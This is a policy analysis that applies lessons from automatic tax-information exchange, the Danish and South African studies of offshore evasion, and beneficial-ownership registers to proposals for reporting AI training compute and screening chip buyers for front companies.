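The form below is an inference from the CRS and from what developers and compute providers already record.

| Field | Nearest CRS equivalent | Who has the information | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Account holder | Compute provider, from the contract | The customer may be a shell company |
| Ultimate parent | Person who controls a passive company | Developer and company registers | Ownership can change during a run |
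| Site | Bank's name and number | Owner of the data centre | One run may use several sites |
| Chip type and number | None | Compute provider, or a developer that owns its chips | The developer may add or remove chips |
| Start and end dates | Calendar year covered | Compute provider, in part | Runs can stop and restart |
| Training compute | Balance and income | Developer | A provider can only estimate it |
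| Purpose | None | Developer | A provider cannot normally see the code |

The report would have to give the total compute for the training run, not a year-end figure like the account balance in a tax report, because a cluster that trained a model in spring may be doing something else on 31 December. It should also give the chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran), because a provider can count those without relying on the developer.

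The 29,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples, running for 100 days, uses 69.6 million chip-hours. At 100% utilisation, it could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. If the developer reported 4 × 10^25 operations, the receiving government could calculate a utilisation of 16%. This is well below the 40% assumed so far and would be a reason to ask what else the chips had been used for.

The report would need one identifier for the company and another for the training run. For the company, governments could use the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that banks and regulators already use and whose database also records many companies' parents. The run would need its own number because a developer could split it between providers. If a developer split a run of 10^26 FLOP equally between providers in two countries, each provider would see 5 × 10^25, half the American threshold, and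 neither would know about the other. The developer's home regulator could add the two reports together if it had issued a number for the run and both providers had to obtain that number before starting work. A developer could still falsely claim that one run was two, but it would have to do so in writing to its regulator.

There are so few leading AI developers that officials could investigate each unmatched report by hand, which no tax authority can do with a million accounts. They would need to do so, because a match rate of 80% would leave four out of 20 training runs unidentified.

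### Which government should receive it

Suppose a French company rents chips in Norway and sells its model to customers in Brazil. If governments copied the CRS, the Norwegian provider would report to the Norwegian government, which would send the record to France but not to Brazil. If the French company belonged to an American group, Norway might also send a copy to the United States, following the CRS rule for passive companies.

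Sending a tax report to the country where the account holder lives makes sense because that country is normally the one owed the money. The risks from an AI model aren't confined to one country. Brazil could require developers to disclose their training compute before selling a model there, but someone could use the model to attack Brazilian computers even if it had no customers in Brazil. Sending every report to every member would solve this problem but would make leaks much more likely. An international body could instead read the reports and warn the countries at risk, which would also help governments that lack the staff to interpret chip counts.

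A report is most useful when the recipient has something to compare it with. France could pass Norway's record to the European Commission, which could check it against the company's notification under the AI Act. The United States would currently have nothing to compare such a record with, since neither California nor New York requires developers to report the compute of each run.

### Notice before the run starts

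Sending reports more often would reduce the delay, but a government that wants to ask about safety measures before training begins needs to know about the run in advance. The 29,000-chip cluster performs about 10^24 operations a day, so it would pass the European threshold on the tenth day of the run. A developer that had not expected to pass it would then have two weeks to notify the Commission. If the Commission took another two weeks to tell a foreign government, that government would learn of the run on day 38, when more than a third of the training was done.

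A developer planning a run of this size books or installs the chips well beforehand, and could file a notice a month before it starts. The notice would only be a forecast, since developers extend runs, abandon them and change the number of chips. Governments would need a second report at the end, with the actual figures. The developer should explain any large gap between the two, although the reason will often be innocent.

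### Trade secrets and national security

Developers would object that these reports reveal trade secrets. From the start date and the number of chips, a competitor could estimate how much a developer was spending and when its next model would appear. Advance notice makes this worse, because the information is most valuable before the run. Governments would object that a hostile state could use a list of sites and chip numbers to learn how much computing power a country has and where it is.

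Tax authorities address similar worries about bank data by limiting how it can be used. Even in tax, these limits have exceptions. According to the United Nations guide, governments may use exchanged data against money laundering and corruption under certain conditions. A breach of these limits may come to light if an authority brings a case with data it should not have used. But if officials quietly told a domestic AI company about a foreign rival's plans, the company could adjust its own plans and leave no evidence. The temptation would be strongest in countries that are trying to build up an AI industry.

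Security assessments would protect better against hackers and careless officials than against a government that meant to misuse the data. The assessments rely on experts from other member countries, who can examine a tax office's computers and procedures. A government might not let the same experts into an agency that handled intelligence about foreign AI projects.

The remaining safeguard is to stop the exchange. Curaçao sent data to 78 partners in 2024 and to none in 2025, because it had suspended exchanges while it reviewed its confidentiality arrangements. Suspension protects only the records that haven't been sent yet. For bank accounts, most of the value lies in the records still to come each year, so the threat of losing them gives a partner a strong reason to keep the earlier ones confidential. The threat might be weaker for AI, because a single notice about the largest training run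 of the year might be worth more to a rival government than everything it would lose by being cut off.

Military training runs would probably be exempt from any agreement, just as the CRS does not require banks to report government accounts. But if a company trained both civilian and military models on one cluster, the exempt work would leave many chip-hours unexplained, and a foreign government could not tell secret military work from a hidden commercial run.

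The home government could reduce these risks by keeping the full record and sending abroad only the developer's name, the run number, the month it starts and a broad band of training compute, such as 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. A recipient with a specific concern could then ask for more. Tax authorities already combine automatic exchange with requests, and in 2023 they received nearly 2,000 requests that followed up on automatically exchanged data. Requests work better once the automatic report has supplied a name. But a government that saw only the band could not calculate utilisation for itself, and would have to trust that the developer's home government had checked the figures.

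## How much evasion automatic exchange removed

To measure how much tax evasion automatic exchange has prevented, economists need to compare what foreign banks reported about people with what the same people told their tax authority, not just count the reports that governments exchange. They have now made this comparison in Denmark, South Africa and France.

### Money that came home to Denmark

The most complete evidence comes from Denmark. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) links the roughly 650,000 reports that the Danish authorities receive from foreign banks each year to tax returns, wealth records and cross-border bank transfers for the whole population.

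A Dane with hidden money abroad could respond to the CRS by bringing it home before the reports began. The foreign bank would then have nothing to report, so Boas and colleagues looked for such cases in the transfer records that Danish banks give the tax authority. They compared two kinds of transfer from tax havens between 2005 and 2019: money from accounts that the recipient owned, and money from accounts that belonged to someone else, such as a foreign employer. Only the first kind should respond to the CRS. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one percentage change from the other:

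**effect = % change in transfers from own accounts − % change in transfers from other people's accounts**

Both changes are relative to 2012, the year before the G20 endorsed automatic exchange. Boas and colleagues found an effect of about 150%. For example, the effect would be 150% if transfers from own accounts rose from 100 to 280 and the others rose from 100 to 130 (180% − 30%). The two series moved together from 2005 to 2012 and separated in 2013, which suggests that the endorsement caused the difference. Transfers from countries that are not tax havens showed no break in 2013.

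By this estimate, the CRS had led Danes to bring home DKK 13.2 billion (about $2.1 billion) by 2019. The richest 1% accounted for almost all of the effect, and the richest 0.1% for more than half. The owners had apparently been hiding this money, because the foreign wealth they declared did not fall when they brought it home, even though the wealth that Danish institutions reported for them rose by the same amount. Three years later, they were paying about DKK 2.20 more income tax a year for every DKK 100 they had brought back.

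### Declarations, letters and audits

Other Danes left their money abroad and began to declare it. The number of people declaring foreign financial income rose from about 15,000 in 2015 to almost 50,000 in 2020. People began declaring in the first year that the country holding their account reported on, 2016 for some countries and 2017 for others, so the CRS was probably the cause. Most of the new declarations were small. Boas and colleagues attribute DKK 6 billion of newly declared wealth to the CRS, less than half of what was moved back to Denmark. They found no clear change among people who declared more than DKK 100,000 of foreign income a year, perhaps because many of the largest evaders had already moved their money back.

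In mid-2018 the tax authority wrote to some of the people it had matched to a report for 2016, telling them it knew about their accounts. In June, 8% of the recipients corrected their 2016 tax returns, compared with less than 1% of account holders who received no letter. The authority did not choose the recipients at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but letters are cheap to send.

Audits cost more. Boas and colleagues worked with the tax authority to identify 3,655 people whose banks had reported at least DKK 5,000 more in foreign interest and dividends for 2019 than the people themselves had declared. Auditors examined 543 of them, including 99 of the 100 with the largest gaps and a random selection of the others. From these audits, Boas and colleagues estimate that 78% of the whole group had under-declared their income. Among those with the largest gaps, only 45% had. Many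 of the remaining cases were errors, such as the bank reporting the wrong amount or currency, or the taxpayer entering the income in the wrong place. Overall, the actual under-declaration was about half of the apparent gap, so the authority could not simply bill everyone for the difference.

Danes still failed to declare at least 16% of the interest and dividends that foreign banks reported for 2019. In the earlier Danish audits, the rate for income that domestic employers and banks reported was only 0.3%. Third-party reporting seems to work much less well across borders. Denmark cannot easily audit a bank in Singapore, and its officials struggle to use the reports automatically because of errors, failed matches and tax already withheld abroad. But 2019 was only the third full year of reporting for most countries, and some people may not yet have realised that the tax authority had their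 data.

### Accounts that no bank reported

Boas and colleagues also used the transfer records to look for missing reports. If someone in Denmark sent money to or from their own foreign account in both 2019 and 2020, they must have had the account at the end of 2019, and the foreign bank should normally have reported it. They found 20,383 such people, but could link only 48% of them to a report from the country concerned.

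Some of the other reports had probably arrived without enough information to identify the owner. Among all the reports on individuals that Denmark received, the match rate was 68%. If it was the same for this group, the share of people for whom no report arrived was:

**(68% − 48%) / 68% = nearly 30%**

The missing accounts were smaller than average and held about 17% of the group's foreign wealth. An account may have been missing because the bank broke the rules, or because the customer used a loophole or moved to Denmark without telling the bank. The share of accounts that were missing had fallen from 81% for 2016, when few countries were exchanging data, to 26% for 2018, but did not fall further in 2019. The share could be higher among all foreign accounts, because people in this group had used transfers that the Danish authorities could see, which a careful evader might avoid.

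### Where the 70% comes from

Boas and colleagues combined these results to estimate how far the CRS had reduced the offshore tax gap. They first calculated how much wealth Danes would have held abroad in their own names in 2019 without the CRS. They added the wealth that banks reported (DKK 53.1 billion), the wealth that banks should have reported but apparently did not (11.1 billion) and the money that people had moved back to Denmark (13.2 billion). They then subtracted the 47.4 billion that people would have declared anyway from the total of about 77.5 billion, which left DKK 30.1 billion that would have stayed hidden.

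| What happened to it | DKK billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Owners brought it home | 13.2 | 44% |
| Owners left it abroad but began to declare it | 6.0 | 20% |
| Banks reported it, but owners did not declare it | 3.6 | 12% |
| It remained hidden | 7.3 | 24% |

Owners brought home about 40% of the hidden wealth and began to declare about another 20%. About 10% more became visible to the tax authority but was not declared. Together, these make up the headline 70% fall in the gap. Auditors had caught only 3% of the hidden wealth. Excluding what they could have caught but had not, the fall was 67%.

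Boas and colleagues give a range of 56% to 95%, which reflects the statistical uncertainty in the first three rows. The range assumes that the hidden wealth total of 30.1 billion is right, but that total depends on how much people would have declared anyway, which is very uncertain (23.3 to 71.5 billion). If they would have declared 23.3 billion, hidden wealth would have been about 54 billion, and the same responses would have closed only 42% of the gap. The 71.5 billion figure is impossible, because it would leave less hidden wealth than what became visible. The calculation also omits money people moved into assets the CRS does not cover, such as a flat in London.

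An older estimate, based on international investment statistics for 2007, long before the CRS, lends some support to the DKK 30.1 billion that Boas and colleagues calculated. Adjusted for the growth of the Danish economy, it implies that DKK 27.2 billion would have been hidden in 2019.

All these figures concern accounts that people hold in their own names. Holding companies own 46% of the household wealth in the reports. The evidence on these companies is thinner, and includes audits of only 26 of 4,619 companies. But even if the CRS had no effect on them, the extra tax from individuals was 7.7 times what the system cost the Danish tax authority and banks.

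### South Africa, where half stayed undeclared

South Africans declared about $200 million of foreign financial income a year from 2012 to 2015, and about $400 million a year from 2017 onwards. But Johannesen and colleagues calculate from the bank reports that South Africans' true foreign income was around $800 million a year. About half therefore stayed undeclared, although the tax authority had been told about the accounts. The calculation includes an estimate of capital gains, which banks do not report. For interest and dividends alone, the undeclared share was about 60%.

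People with the largest accounts responded the most. Between 2015 and 2017, the number of people declaring more than $100,000 of foreign income almost tripled, while the number declaring less than $10,000 barely changed. In Denmark, by contrast, most of those who began to declare had small accounts. Johannesen and colleagues suggest that Danes with large undeclared accounts had already closed them, or that the Danish authorities pursued small accounts more strictly.

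To find out why so many South Africans continued to evade tax, Johannesen and colleagues estimated the risk of being caught. They compared people who had declared their foreign income with people who had not, but who were of similar age and income and had similar foreign income from the same countries. About 10% of people with foreign income had their tax return corrected after an audit. Failing to declare the income raised this risk by only about one percentage point on average. The increase was close to zero for the smaller half of undeclared amounts and nearly five points for the largest 1%. If the authority had checked every report against the owner's tax return, almost everyone who hid income would have been caught.

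The authority's choice of whom to audit made matters worse. People who hid their foreign income were about five percentage points less likely to be audited than those who declared it. Johannesen and colleagues think that declaring foreign income made a person's finances look complicated enough to examine. Once auditors had opened a case, they corrected evaders' returns more often than those of people who had declared. The Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's summary of the study, *Does automatic information exchange work in developing countries?*, says the likely reason for the low overall risk is that the authority did not systematically compare the two sets of figures.

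In the simple model of evasion, with a penalty equal to the tax, the chance of detection has to reach 50% before evading costs as much on average as paying the tax. An extra five percentage points would not normally be enough. Owners of large accounts may have expected far more checking than they got, or feared prosecution more than the fine.

### France, and the trouble with counting deposits

The number of taxpayers in France who declared a foreign account rose from fewer than 150,000 in 2012 to nearly 400,000 in 2018 (Davoine, Le Guern Herry et al., *Global Transparency and Tax Enforcement on Foreign Capital*, 2026). The increase in declared foreign income came entirely from people who had not declared an account before the G20's announcement.

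Many of them came forward through a disclosure programme that ran from 2013 to 2017. Participants paid their back taxes with reduced penalties and could in practice expect to avoid prosecution. About 45,000 households disclosed €32 billion, compared with an estimated €7 billion under a similar programme in 2009, when foreign accounts were much harder to detect. Later reports from banks largely matched what participants had declared.

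French taxpayers had another reason to disclose hidden wealth besides the CRS, because in 2013 French courts began convicting people named on a leaked list of HSBC's Swiss clients. Davoine and colleagues do not estimate how much wealth remained hidden, so there is no French figure to compare with the Danish 70%. According to Boas and colleagues, a 2026 study of Colombia by Pierre Bachas and others found large improvements in compliance.

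Before economists could use individual records, they mostly studied total bank deposits, which are hard to interpret. Suppose a French resident has €1 million hidden in a Swiss bank. She might bring it home, move it to a country outside the CRS or buy a house in London. Swiss deposits fall by €1 million in all three cases, but only in the first does the French tax authority learn of the money. If she instead leaves the money in Switzerland and starts to declare it, she is no longer evading tax, but Swiss deposits do not change.

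Economists disagree about what the same studies show. Davoine and colleagues cite four studies of falling deposits in tax havens as consistent with people bringing their money home. Johannesen and colleagues list three of the four, including a 2020 study by Elisa Casi and others, as evidence of people trying to escape the new rules. Both could be right, since some depositors may have brought their money home while others tried to escape the rules.

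### From Denmark to the world

The widely repeated claim that automatic exchange has reduced offshore tax evasion worldwide by a factor of three is based on Danish results. If 70% of hidden wealth becomes visible, 30% remains, slightly less than a third. Parrinello reproduces a chart from the EU Tax Observatory's 2024 report that applies scenarios based on the Danish results to household offshore wealth worldwide.

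There are some grounds for applying the Danish results to other countries. Boas and colleagues point out that nearly all important offshore banks have at least one Danish customer, and that these banks send reports in the same format to more than 100 tax authorities. The Danish authority also did not use the data unusually aggressively. But Boas and colleagues extend their conclusions only to countries with well-funded tax authorities, and Parrinello also warns that other countries may not see the same reduction.

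A second estimate from the EU Tax Observatory suggests that the worldwide effect was smaller. The Observatory compared the wealth that banks in tax havens report under the CRS with independent estimates of the wealth held there, and found that the reported amount was about 40% lower. The analysis is preliminary, and banks may have had no duty to report some of the missing wealth. The missing share is still much larger than the 17% in the Danish transfer sample, although that sample covered only accounts people held in their own names and included countries that are not tax havens.

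More than 90% of offshore wealth was hidden before the reforms. If 40% is still missing from the reports, and tax authorities tax all the rest, the hidden share has fallen to 40%, a factor of just over two. If account holders also leave half of the reported wealth undeclared, as South Africans did with their income, the hidden share is 70% and the factor is only about 1.3. These calculations are rough illustrations, not estimates, because some owners declare accounts that their banks fail to report. But they show that a result from one rich country is not enough to determine the worldwide figure.

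### Compute reports that nobody checks

For AI, the South African results suggest that sending the data would not be enough. Suppose Norway sent France a report on a French developer that had failed to notify the European Commission of a training run. The developer would have little to fear unless an official routinely compared such reports with the notifications the Commission had received.

The comparison would have to start with the reports from compute providers. If officials started with developers' own notifications and investigated only those, they would repeat the South African mistake by inspecting only the developers that declared their runs and missing those that stayed silent.

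When a large rental has no matching notification, the regulator could start with a letter, as the Danish tax authority did. It should not assume that the developer is guilty, because more than half of the largest gaps in the Danish audits turned out not to be under-declared income. The developer might have used the chips for experiments or to run finished models for customers.

A developer that had hidden an earlier run might also be reluctant to start reporting honestly, in case its first report led officials to the old one. A regulator could borrow from the French programme and give developers a limited period to declare past runs for a reduced penalty, before providers began reporting to it.

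### Five hidden runs

A finance ministry can be pleased with a system that recovers 70% of the missing tax, because that money pays for public services even if other people keep cheating. AI safety is different, because an undeclared dangerous model could do the same harm however many other developers had reported theirs.

Suppose that five developers each hide a training run, and that a regulator has a 70% chance of finding any one of them. If the chances are independent, the probability of finding all five is:

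**0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.17**

The regulator would miss at least one run about 83% of the time. To have a 90% chance of finding all five, it would need a 98% chance of finding each. But the chances might not be independent. If all five developers relied on the same dishonest compute provider, the regulator might find all five runs or none, depending on whether it exposed that provider.

The 70% detection rate in this example is invented. The Danish 70% is the fall in a tax gap, not the chance of catching a particular evader. Most of that fall came from people who brought their money home or declared it without being caught. A compute-reporting system could likewise persuade most developers to declare their runs and still be poor at finding the rest, who might be the ones with the most to conceal.

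The average may understate the effect on the largest training runs, which are few and conspicuous. In South Africa, holders of large accounts responded most strongly, and the added risk of an audit correction was also highest for the largest undeclared amounts. In Denmark, people who made large transfers accounted for the entire increase in repatriated money. If AI developers behave similarly, they would be most likely to declare their largest runs, and a regulator could concentrate its limited staff on those.

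But even South Africans at the very top of the income distribution still failed to declare about 40% of their foreign income. And a regulator that searched only for the largest sites would probably miss a training run just above the European threshold.

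## Identifying the owner behind a company

Even a complete report is of little use if the bank account or compute rental contract is in the name of a shell company whose owner is unknown.

### Shares, votes and control

Most laws treat someone as a company's beneficial owner if they either hold a large enough share of it, often 25%, directly or through other companies, or can direct it by some other means, such as a right to appoint most of its directors. British, European and American law all use both the ownership and control tests, with small differences such as whether a stake of exactly 25% counts.

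The ownership test gets harder when companies own one another. Suppose Anna owns 60% of Company X, and X owns 40% of Company Y. Multiplying along the chain gives:

**Anna's indirect share of Y = 60% × 40% = 24%**

By this method, Anna falls just short of 25%. But she can outvote everyone else at X, so she decides how X uses its 40% of Y. Under a rule based on control, the whole 40% would count as hers and she would be reported.

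Suppose four people each hold 24% of Y through their own shell companies, and an employee holds the last 4%. Nobody reaches 25% by either method. If the four have agreed to vote together, they control Y jointly, but the bank can identify them as controllers only if it knows about the agreement, which they may never have written down. When a bank can't identify anyone under either test, the CRS requires it to report a senior manager of the company instead. The manager may be a hired director in another country, and the report then goes to that country's tax authority.

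Governments could lower the threshold, so that hiding an owner would take more shareholders, any of whom might expose the arrangement. It takes at least five shareholders to keep everyone below 25%, 11 to keep everyone below 10% and 21 to keep everyone below 5%. If each has a 1% chance of exposing the arrangement, as in the earlier example of a firm's employees, the chance that at least one does so rises from about 5% with five shareholders to 19% with 21. A lower threshold would also mean more paperwork for honest companies. That objection is serious when millions of companies have to report, but it would be weak if only a few dozen AI developers did.

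### Swiss accounts with Panamanian owners

From 2005, the European Union's Savings Directive required banks in the EU and 15 offshore centres to either report the interest that EU residents earned or deduct tax from it. Banks identified these residents only by the name on the account. Switzerland and most of the other offshore centres chose the tax, which started at 15%, rose to 35% by 2011 and let clients stay anonymous. Clients who allowed the bank to report their interest were exempt from the tax, so only tax evaders had a reason to react to it.

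The tax applied to accounts that people held in their own names. If a German saver transferred her Swiss account to a company in Panama, the bank treated the owner as Panamanian and deducted nothing.

Johannesen (2014), in *Tax evasion and Swiss bank deposits*, compared the Swiss deposits of EU residents with those of people from elsewhere, whom the tax did not affect. The EU deposits fell by 30–40% relative to the others in two quarters, the one before the tax began and the one after. Swiss deposits with owners in Panama, a leading supplier of shell companies, rose steeply, and some money moved to havens outside the Directive. Johannesen found no sign that much of the withdrawn money went home. Deposits from countries with low taxes on interest, where bringing money home would have cost least, fell no further than the rest.

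Deposit totals cannot show that a particular German put an account in the name of a particular Panamanian company, but a second set of Swiss figures makes it hard to explain the totals any other way. In *Tax Evasion and the “Swiss Cheese” Regulation*, Martínez-Toledano and Roussille (2024) studied fiduciary deposits, which a Swiss bank places with a foreign bank on a client's behalf. EU residents directly held about 25% of these deposits before 2005 and 15% after the tax began. The share held by residents of other non-haven countries did not change.

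Martínez-Toledano and Roussille calculate that 73% of the wealth that EU residents kept in Switzerland was still undeclared and untaxed in 2013. Shell companies were only part of the reason. The Directive's tax covered interest but not dividends, and foreign clients had begun replacing bonds with shares before it took effect. EU governments together collected an average of $104 million a year from the Directive, or 0.002% of their tax revenue.

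The Directive took effect about eight months after Switzerland signed its agreement with the EU, which left plenty of time to form a company. An AI developer could put a rental contract in another company's name in that time, so a compute-reporting rule that recorded only the customer's name would probably have a similar result.

### Half of the wealth in 3% of the accounts

The CRS closed part of this gap by requiring banks to identify the people behind passive companies. *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS* (Boas, Collin and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer picture of how often this works. It is the original source of the figures from 16 countries in which entities hold 3% of accounts but 48% of the wealth. The 48% is an average, and the share varies widely by country: entities hold 16% of South Africans' reported wealth and 82% of Danes'.

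In the five countries that supplied a breakdown, passive companies hold about a quarter of all reported wealth. Most of the other wealth held by entities presumably belongs to active companies, and banks do not report who owns those companies. This remainder is very large in Norway, where entities hold 79% of reported wealth and passive companies only 18%. Passive companies are more common in financial centres, where they hold 63% of the wealth reported to Denmark, compared with 17% in other countries.

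Tax authorities find accounts held by entities, such as companies, much harder to trace. Overall match rates range from 82% in Germany to 96% in Norway and Spain, but the rate for entity accounts is 72% in Belgium and only 39% in Germany. In Denmark and Britain, only about 60% of the accounts held by passive companies came with information on the beneficial owner. For the rest, the authority knew that a company had an account but not which of its taxpayers, if any, was behind it.

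Boas, Collin and colleagues attribute the low rates partly to the lack of a company number that is valid in every country. A foreign bank often does not have the number a company uses at home. A passive company may also have several owners, and the authority has to identify each one separately.

Because entities hold so much of the money, a match rate based on the number of accounts is too flattering. Entities hold 2% of the accounts reported to Germany and half of the wealth, so an overall rate of 82% implies about 83% for individuals. If large and small accounts of each type are equally easy to match, then:

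**share of wealth matched = (50% × 83%) + (50% × 39%) = 61%**

A regulator that received compute reports should likewise measure its success by the FLOP it could attribute to a known developer. If it identified the developers behind 19 out of 20 training runs but the remaining run was the largest, a 95% match rate would be misleading.

### Registers that relied on the owner's word

A bank or compute provider that doubts what a customer has said about its ownership would naturally check a government register of company owners. Britain opened one of the first in 2016. Companies had to name anyone who held more than 25% of the shares or votes, or who had control by other means, and the public could search the entries online. But the registrar, Companies House, did not ask for proof. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) mentions a beneficial owner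 called Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven, and another called Mr XXXXXX.

A 2023 law gave Companies House the power to question and reject suspicious filings. Since November 2025, new directors and beneficial owners have had to prove their identity, and existing ones were given a year to do the same. These checks should remove made-up names such as "Mr XXXXXX". They will do less about a real person who lends his name to someone else, because a passport doesn't prove that he owns the company.

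In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Britain added a register for foreign companies that own British property. These companies must name their beneficial owners, and a British-regulated professional, such as a lawyer or accountant, must verify the information. A company that fails to register generally can't sell, mortgage or grant a long lease on the property. Britain can enforce this without the cooperation of the company's home country because the property is in Britain. One weakness was that the public could not at first see who was behind the trusts that owned some of these companies.

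A data centre can't leave the country, so a government could refuse a grid connection, or a licence to import chips, until the buyer had named its owners and an independent party had verified them. This wouldn't help identify the owners of a company that rented chips in someone else's data centre and had no fixed property to lose.

A 2015 directive required European Union members to set up registers of companies' beneficial owners, and in 2018 the EU opened them to the public. On 22 November 2022 the Court of Justice struck down public access, holding that it seriously interfered with owners' privacy and went beyond what was strictly necessary to fight money laundering. Several countries closed their registers to the public within days. Tax authorities and police kept their access, so journalists and campaigners lost the most. A 2024 directive gives them access again if they have a legitimate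 interest, and member states were supposed to apply those provisions by July 2026.

A register of compute buyers would probably be closed to the public from the start, since developers would object on grounds of trade secrecy as well as privacy. Officials would then have to spot false entries themselves, which they could do with a few dozen names to check.

### The American register

The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was meant to create the largest register of company owners. Companies would tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control over them, and FinCEN would keep the information private. FinCEN began collecting reports in January 2024 but exempted American companies in March 2025 under an interim rule.

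The exemption of US companies and US persons from reporting beneficial owners is now permanent. The U.S. Department of the Treasury announced the final rule on 11 August and said that FinCEN would also delete what Americans had already reported (*FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the reporting duty as a burden on millions of law-abiding business owners. The rule took effect on 14 August, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues). Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

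On 27 October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, they argue that FinCEN has in effect rewritten the law to exempt nearly every company Congress intended to cover. Oregon leads the case, and its Department of Justice presents the law as a tool for police and prosecutors in *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026). The exemption remains in force while the case proceeds. Sidley could not tell whether FinCEN had already begun to delete the data.

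This matters for compute because the largest cloud companies are in the United States. Egan and Heim proposed that American compute providers verify their customers' beneficial owners against official registers. But a customer incorporated in Delaware now has no federal entry to check against, because companies formed in the United States are exempt. A foreign buyer can use this exemption by forming a company in Delaware.

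### Asking 3,773 firms for an anonymous company

Someone who wants a shell company usually buys one from a corporate service provider, a firm that files the paperwork and pays the fees. International anti-money-laundering standards require countries to ensure that authorities can find out who is behind a company, so in practice the provider has to check its customer's identity. Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether providers did so. In 2010 and 2011 they posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 email enquiries to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Each email requested a confidential company and asked what it would cost and which identity documents the provider required.

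The researchers randomly varied which emails firms received, so any difference in the replies was due to the email and not to the kind of firm. Some emails came from a consultant in a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. Others came from a customer who should have worried the provider, such as a procurement consultant from Uzbekistan or someone in Saudi Arabia working for Muslim charities.

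Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for properly certified identification and 22% did not ask for any. Findley and colleagues converted the results into the number of providers a customer would have to approach, on average, to get an offer of a company with no identity check:

**approaches needed = 1 ÷ share of approaches that produce such an offer**

In the international sample the share was 8.4%, so a customer needed to send about 12 emails. This calculation counts firms that never replied as harmless. To test whether these firms were politely refusing suspicious customers by not replying, the researchers later sent them an innocuous enquiry, and most ignored that too.

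Tax havens did better at identifying owners than the OECD countries that had criticized them. A customer seeking an untraceable company had to approach more than 25 providers in the havens, compared with about 10 in the OECD countries. In the separate American sample, 41.5% of the providers that replied asked for no documents, and only 10 out of 1,722 met the international standard.

Providers were no more likely to ask for identification when they read that the rules required it or that breaking the rules could bring penalties. When the customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality, the share of approaches that led to a demand for certified documents fell from 19% to 14%. The share also fell to 15% for customers from corrupt countries, whom providers were supposed to examine more closely.

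The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after Britain and the EU had set up their registers. The results were slightly worse. Offers without any identity check rose from 8.7% to 10% of approaches, and demands for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Findley and colleagues treat the comparison as tentative because the search for providers was more thorough the second time and the industry had changed. Even so, the results make a large improvement unlikely.

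The experiment also doesn't directly test registers, because it recorded whether a provider asked for a passport, whereas registers at the time required only a declaration from the owner. A register might discourage some criminals from forming a company at all, which email enquiries from invented customers could not detect.

Findley and colleagues compared the first round's results with a database of financial-crime laws in 61 jurisdictions and found that providers complied more where the laws were stricter. The laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation in compliance, and the United States did far worse than its laws would suggest. But several countries that licensed and supervised their providers had near-perfect compliance. Supervising the firm that deals with the customer appears to have worked better than asking the customer to fill in a form, although countries that supervise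 closely may differ in other ways.

For AI, a regulator would supervise chip sellers and compute providers. It could test them with the researchers' method, posing as fictitious customers who want a few thousand chips and recording which firms ask for proof of who owns the customer.

### An estate agent that bought chips

Chip buyers have used front companies too. In November 2025 the US Department of Justice announced charges in Florida involving Janford Realtor, which, according to the indictment, had never sold any property. Prosecutors alleged that the defendants used the company to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through third countries without the required licences. Prosecutors also said that 400 A100s, the model before the H100, reached China between October 2024 and January 2025, and that the authorities stopped two later shipments.

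At 40% utilisation, 400 A100s perform about 4 × 10^23 operations in 100 days, or 4% of the European threshold. The case is more interesting because it shows a limit of ownership checks. According to the prosecutors, the company's owners were two of the defendants, who both lived in the United States. A seller who asked for the beneficial owners could have received two correct names and still not have known that the chips were going to China.

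### The ultimate parent

Since November 2023, American export rules have required exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. An exporter therefore needs a licence to supply a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore, just as it would to supply the group itself.

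Many exporters were apparently unsure whether the ultimate-parent test still applied. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved it into a new worldwide licensing rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the new rule's additions. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the test had remained in force throughout. The bureau, part of the Department of Commerce, added that genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* advises exporters to establish a customer's parent and headquarters before shipping, and to review past sales. Since 19 November 2026, the test has also applied to certain customers of foreign data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's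 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The ultimate parent is easier to find than the beneficial owner, since the search ends at a company and large groups publish accounts that name their subsidiaries. But this search can miss the person who owns that company. If a Chinese investor personally owned a holding company that was run from Singapore, the company at the top of the group would be Singaporean, and only a search for the beneficial owner would find the investor. Neither search would have helped with the front company in Florida.

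### The 50% rule

A second American rule covers subsidiaries of companies on trade blacklists, chiefly the Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. A listed company could previously buy through an unlisted subsidiary, although a seller who knew the goods were for the parent broke the law. Under the affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, any foreign company in which listed parties together own 50% or more faces the same restrictions as its owners.

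In an example from Kharon, a company that sells screening data, listed Company A owns 35% of Company C and listed Company B owns 15%. Together they own 50%, so C is restricted. C owns 50% of Company D, so D is restricted too. The calculation starts afresh at each level, so it doesn't matter that multiplying along the chain would give A and B only 25% of D between them. Adding stakes together also deals with the four holders of 24%. If all four were on the list, their combined 96% would put the company well over the limit, even though none of them reached 25%.

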